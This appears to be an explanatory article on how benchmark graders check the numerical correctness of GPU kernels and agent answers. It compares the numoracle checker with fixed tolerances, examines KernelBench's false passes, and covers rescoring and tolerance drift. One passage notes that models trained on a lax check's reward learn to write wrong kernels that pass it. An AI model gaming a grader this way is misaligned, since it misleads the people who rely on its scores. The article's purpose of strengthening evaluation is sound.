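The largest difference came from kernels that cut off digits instead of rounding. numoracle caught all 11 of these in Liger-Kernel, while the best fixed tolerance caught 3. numoracle missed eight planted errors. Three of them misplaced ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero in normalisation. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and a program computes 1/√x + ε instead of 1/√(x + ε). At x = 1 the results differ by about 1.5 parts in a million, which is far too little to show in a 16-bit format. At x = 10⁻⁶ the wrong result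 is 41% too large. When Shi used rows close to zero, numoracle caught all three. Catching a missed error may therefore require a different input rather than a tighter tolerance.

### What tuning a fixed tolerance can achieve

Some of the 400 tuned settings described earlier caught 50 of the 53 planted errors in Liger-Kernel, as many as numoracle caught. But each of these settings also failed at least 12% of the correct runs on the main inputs and at least 35% of the correct runs on rows close to zero.

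The trade-off was less severe for the other libraries. With false failures limited to 1%, the best tuned setting caught 22 of 27 planted errors in Unsloth, and numoracle caught 25. With so few errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Fixed tolerances did much better on the inputs Shi had chosen them for. In one experiment, Shi used every correct run and every planted error to pick the best tolerance for each operation and number format. These tolerances caught 52 of the 53 Liger errors without failing a correct run, but on rows close to zero they failed 70% of correct runs. Simpler tolerances, which set atol and rtol to the same value, the smallest that passed every correct run, caught 44 to 47 errors, depending on the reference.

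Many agent tasks have only one data set, and for those a builder can use the simpler method. The smallest tolerance that passes a varied collection of correct programs is a sensible starting point. The builder then adds a margin for correct programs outside the collection. A separate bound for each input is useful when the data change between runs.

### How far the trials can be trusted

Shi designed the checker, the correct variants and the planted errors, and the comparison includes nobody else's results. The 33,960 runs are not independent trials because they share 13 operations and many of the same inputs. The 3/n rule therefore does not apply, and Shi derives no confidence limit from the runs. Most of them used an earlier version of numoracle. After correcting mistakes in its error calculations, Shi repeated the trials only for two groups of kernels and three old bugs.

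On each GPU, 634 results on unusual inputs were inconclusive, and Shi counts them as neither detections nor false failures. This is fair to the programs, but a checker could get a perfect record by declining to judge the hard cases, so an evaluation should report the number of inconclusive results alongside the error rates.

Planted errors are also not a random sample of the mistakes that people and agents make, so Shi tested numoracle on seven real bugs from the histories of Liger-Kernel and Unsloth. Shi ran the code from before and after each fix on the same inputs and counted a detection only if the old version failed and the new one passed. numoracle detected six of the seven bugs and never failed a corrected version. It missed the GEGLU change, in which the old version was accurate but disagreed with the standard implementation. Where Shi could rerun a project's own test from before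 the fix, those tests caught only one bug.

The most lopsided result came from a loss function bug that kept an intermediate result in too low a precision. numoracle detected the bug on 128 of 200 inputs. A tolerance around a PyTorch reference, set as a developer might have set it, detected the bug on 1 input and failed the corrected code on 101. Builders of agent tasks can likewise collect real errors from wrong answers that reviewers have confirmed and from the history of corrections to the code behind a task.

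### What KernelBench's check misses

KernelBench, the GPU code benchmark mentioned earlier, originally tested each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed shape, with atol = rtol = 0.01. Developers also use results like these as the reward when they train models to write kernels. These models learn to write kernels that pass, including wrong ones that the check misses.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares this check with a stricter one on 2,638 kernels:

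| | Passes the stricter check | Fails the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes KernelBench's check | 985 | 1,487 |
| Fails KernelBench's check | 14 | 152 |

The 1,487 kernels in the upper right are false passes only if the stricter check is right, and the people who designed that check also made the comparison. A badly chosen tolerance in the stricter check can't explain the disagreement over 958 of them, because they failed a test that has no tolerance. Those 958 are broken if the task required what that test checks for. Whether the other 529 are broken depends more on which tolerance is appropriate.

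KernelBench's check still passed 1,263 kernels that the stricter check failed when its tolerance was tightened a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁴ in single precision. That is only 15% fewer than with the original tolerance. The counts shifted slightly when the designers repeated the comparison, from 1,487 to 1,482 and from 14 to 15, because both checks draw random inputs and 126 of the kernels give varying results.

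Much of the remaining problem comes from the test inputs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that some faulty kernels work at the one input shape a benchmark tests and fail at others. Suppose a kernel adds up an array in blocks of 256 numbers and ignores any remainder. An array of 4,096 numbers fills exactly 16 blocks, so the sum is correct and no tolerance can reveal the bug. An array of 1,000 fills only three blocks, so the kernel drops the last 232 numbers, an error that almost any tolerance would catch.

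The tolerances were also loose, typically 10 to 1,000 times the kernels' actual error. The alternative check in that work caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. By the formula above, 15 passes out of 15 are still compatible with a false-failure rate of 18%.

*Measuring the Checker* (2026) describes a far larger test, with 10,303 automatically generated faults in 188 correct kernels. The test counts a missed fault against a check only if a known input makes the faulty kernel give a wrong result, which is true for 7,384 of the faults. This rule excludes harmless edits, like the constant added to every measurement, but it may also exclude some real faults that need a rarer input.

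The same work separates the effects of two changes in KernelBench-Verified, a hardened version of the benchmark. Four hidden kinds of input account for 4.0 percentage points of its improvement, and a tighter tolerance accounts for 4.5. The hidden inputs mostly differ in scale, so they don't catch faults in how kernels handle shapes and indices. A third approach, which uses automatically varied inputs, failed correct kernels 107 times. If a check is made stricter without being run on correct variants, it can pass fewer wrong answers but fail more correct ones.

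### Reviewing and rescoring after release

Agents' answers are the most realistic test cases for a grader, and most of them arrive after release. Reading every answer is rarely practical, but a builder can use the ratios to decide which to read first. A good order is failing answers with a ratio below about 10, then passing answers with a ratio close to 1 and a random sample of the rest. The random sample can catch wrong answers that have small ratios. If several agents independently report the same rejected number, the reference value or the prompt is likely to be at fault, as the regrading of CORE-Bench illustrates.

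Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and a developer complains that their agent failed with an answer 0.012 from the reference. A reviewer finds the answer correct, so the builder widens the tolerance to 0.015 but changes only that verdict. Two older answers by other agents, 0.011 and 0.014 from the reference, would pass under the new tolerance but still count as failures, so only the first agent gains a point.

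The builder needs to store every answer at full precision along with its verdict, so that a new tolerance or reference value can be applied to all past answers in a few seconds. Some verdicts may change from pass to fail. Each published score should carry the grader's version number, because rankings that mix scores from two versions may reflect when agents were tested rather than how well they did. If the grader recomputes answers on hidden inputs, the builder also has to keep the agents' programs and the environment they ran in.

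The variants and planted errors should be rerun after every change to the grader. In the example, this would show how many planted errors would now pass because their ratio is between 1 and 1.5. New cases can also be added over time. When Shi was developing numoracle and a correct program exceeded its calculated bound, Shi kept the input as a permanent test.

### Keeping tolerances from drifting

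Without such checks, tolerances tend to widen, as they did in the 11 GPU kernel libraries that Shi searched. The ratio of loosenings to tightenings given earlier is an estimate. A program flagged 125 changes that seemed to loosen a tolerance and 70 that seemed to tighten one. Shi then checked 40 of each against the code and confirmed 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings. Scaling up gives

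(125 × 35/40) / (70 × 25/40) ≈ 109 / 44 ≈ 2.5

loosenings for every tightening. With samples this small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 3. The count says nothing about how large the changes were, and some of the loosenings surely corrected tolerances that had failed honest code. Still, 45% of the relative tolerances for bf16 in the current test code are at least as loose as PyTorch's default.

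A written record makes it possible to tell a correction from a concession. For each loosened tolerance, it should contain:

- the old and new values, and the date;
- the correct answer that failed, with the reason it counts as correct;
- the other remedies the builder considered, such as a better reference value or a clearer prompt;
- the planted errors that pass at the new value and failed at the old one.

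If the last list is long, the builder should change the question instead.

In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, each operation may override the default tolerance for a number format, because some calculations unavoidably lose more accuracy than others. Their published standard recommends that no override exceed ten times the default. The grader stores the tolerance it used with every result, so readers can tell whether an answer passed under the default or a looser tolerance.

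A cap set as a multiple of the default limit gets looser when the default does. In single precision, the default limit on the average relative error is 0.012%, so the cap allows 0.12%. In bf16, the default is 0.78%, so the cap allows 7.8%. If the separate limit on single entries rises in proportion, one entry in a bf16 array could be off by 78% and still pass.
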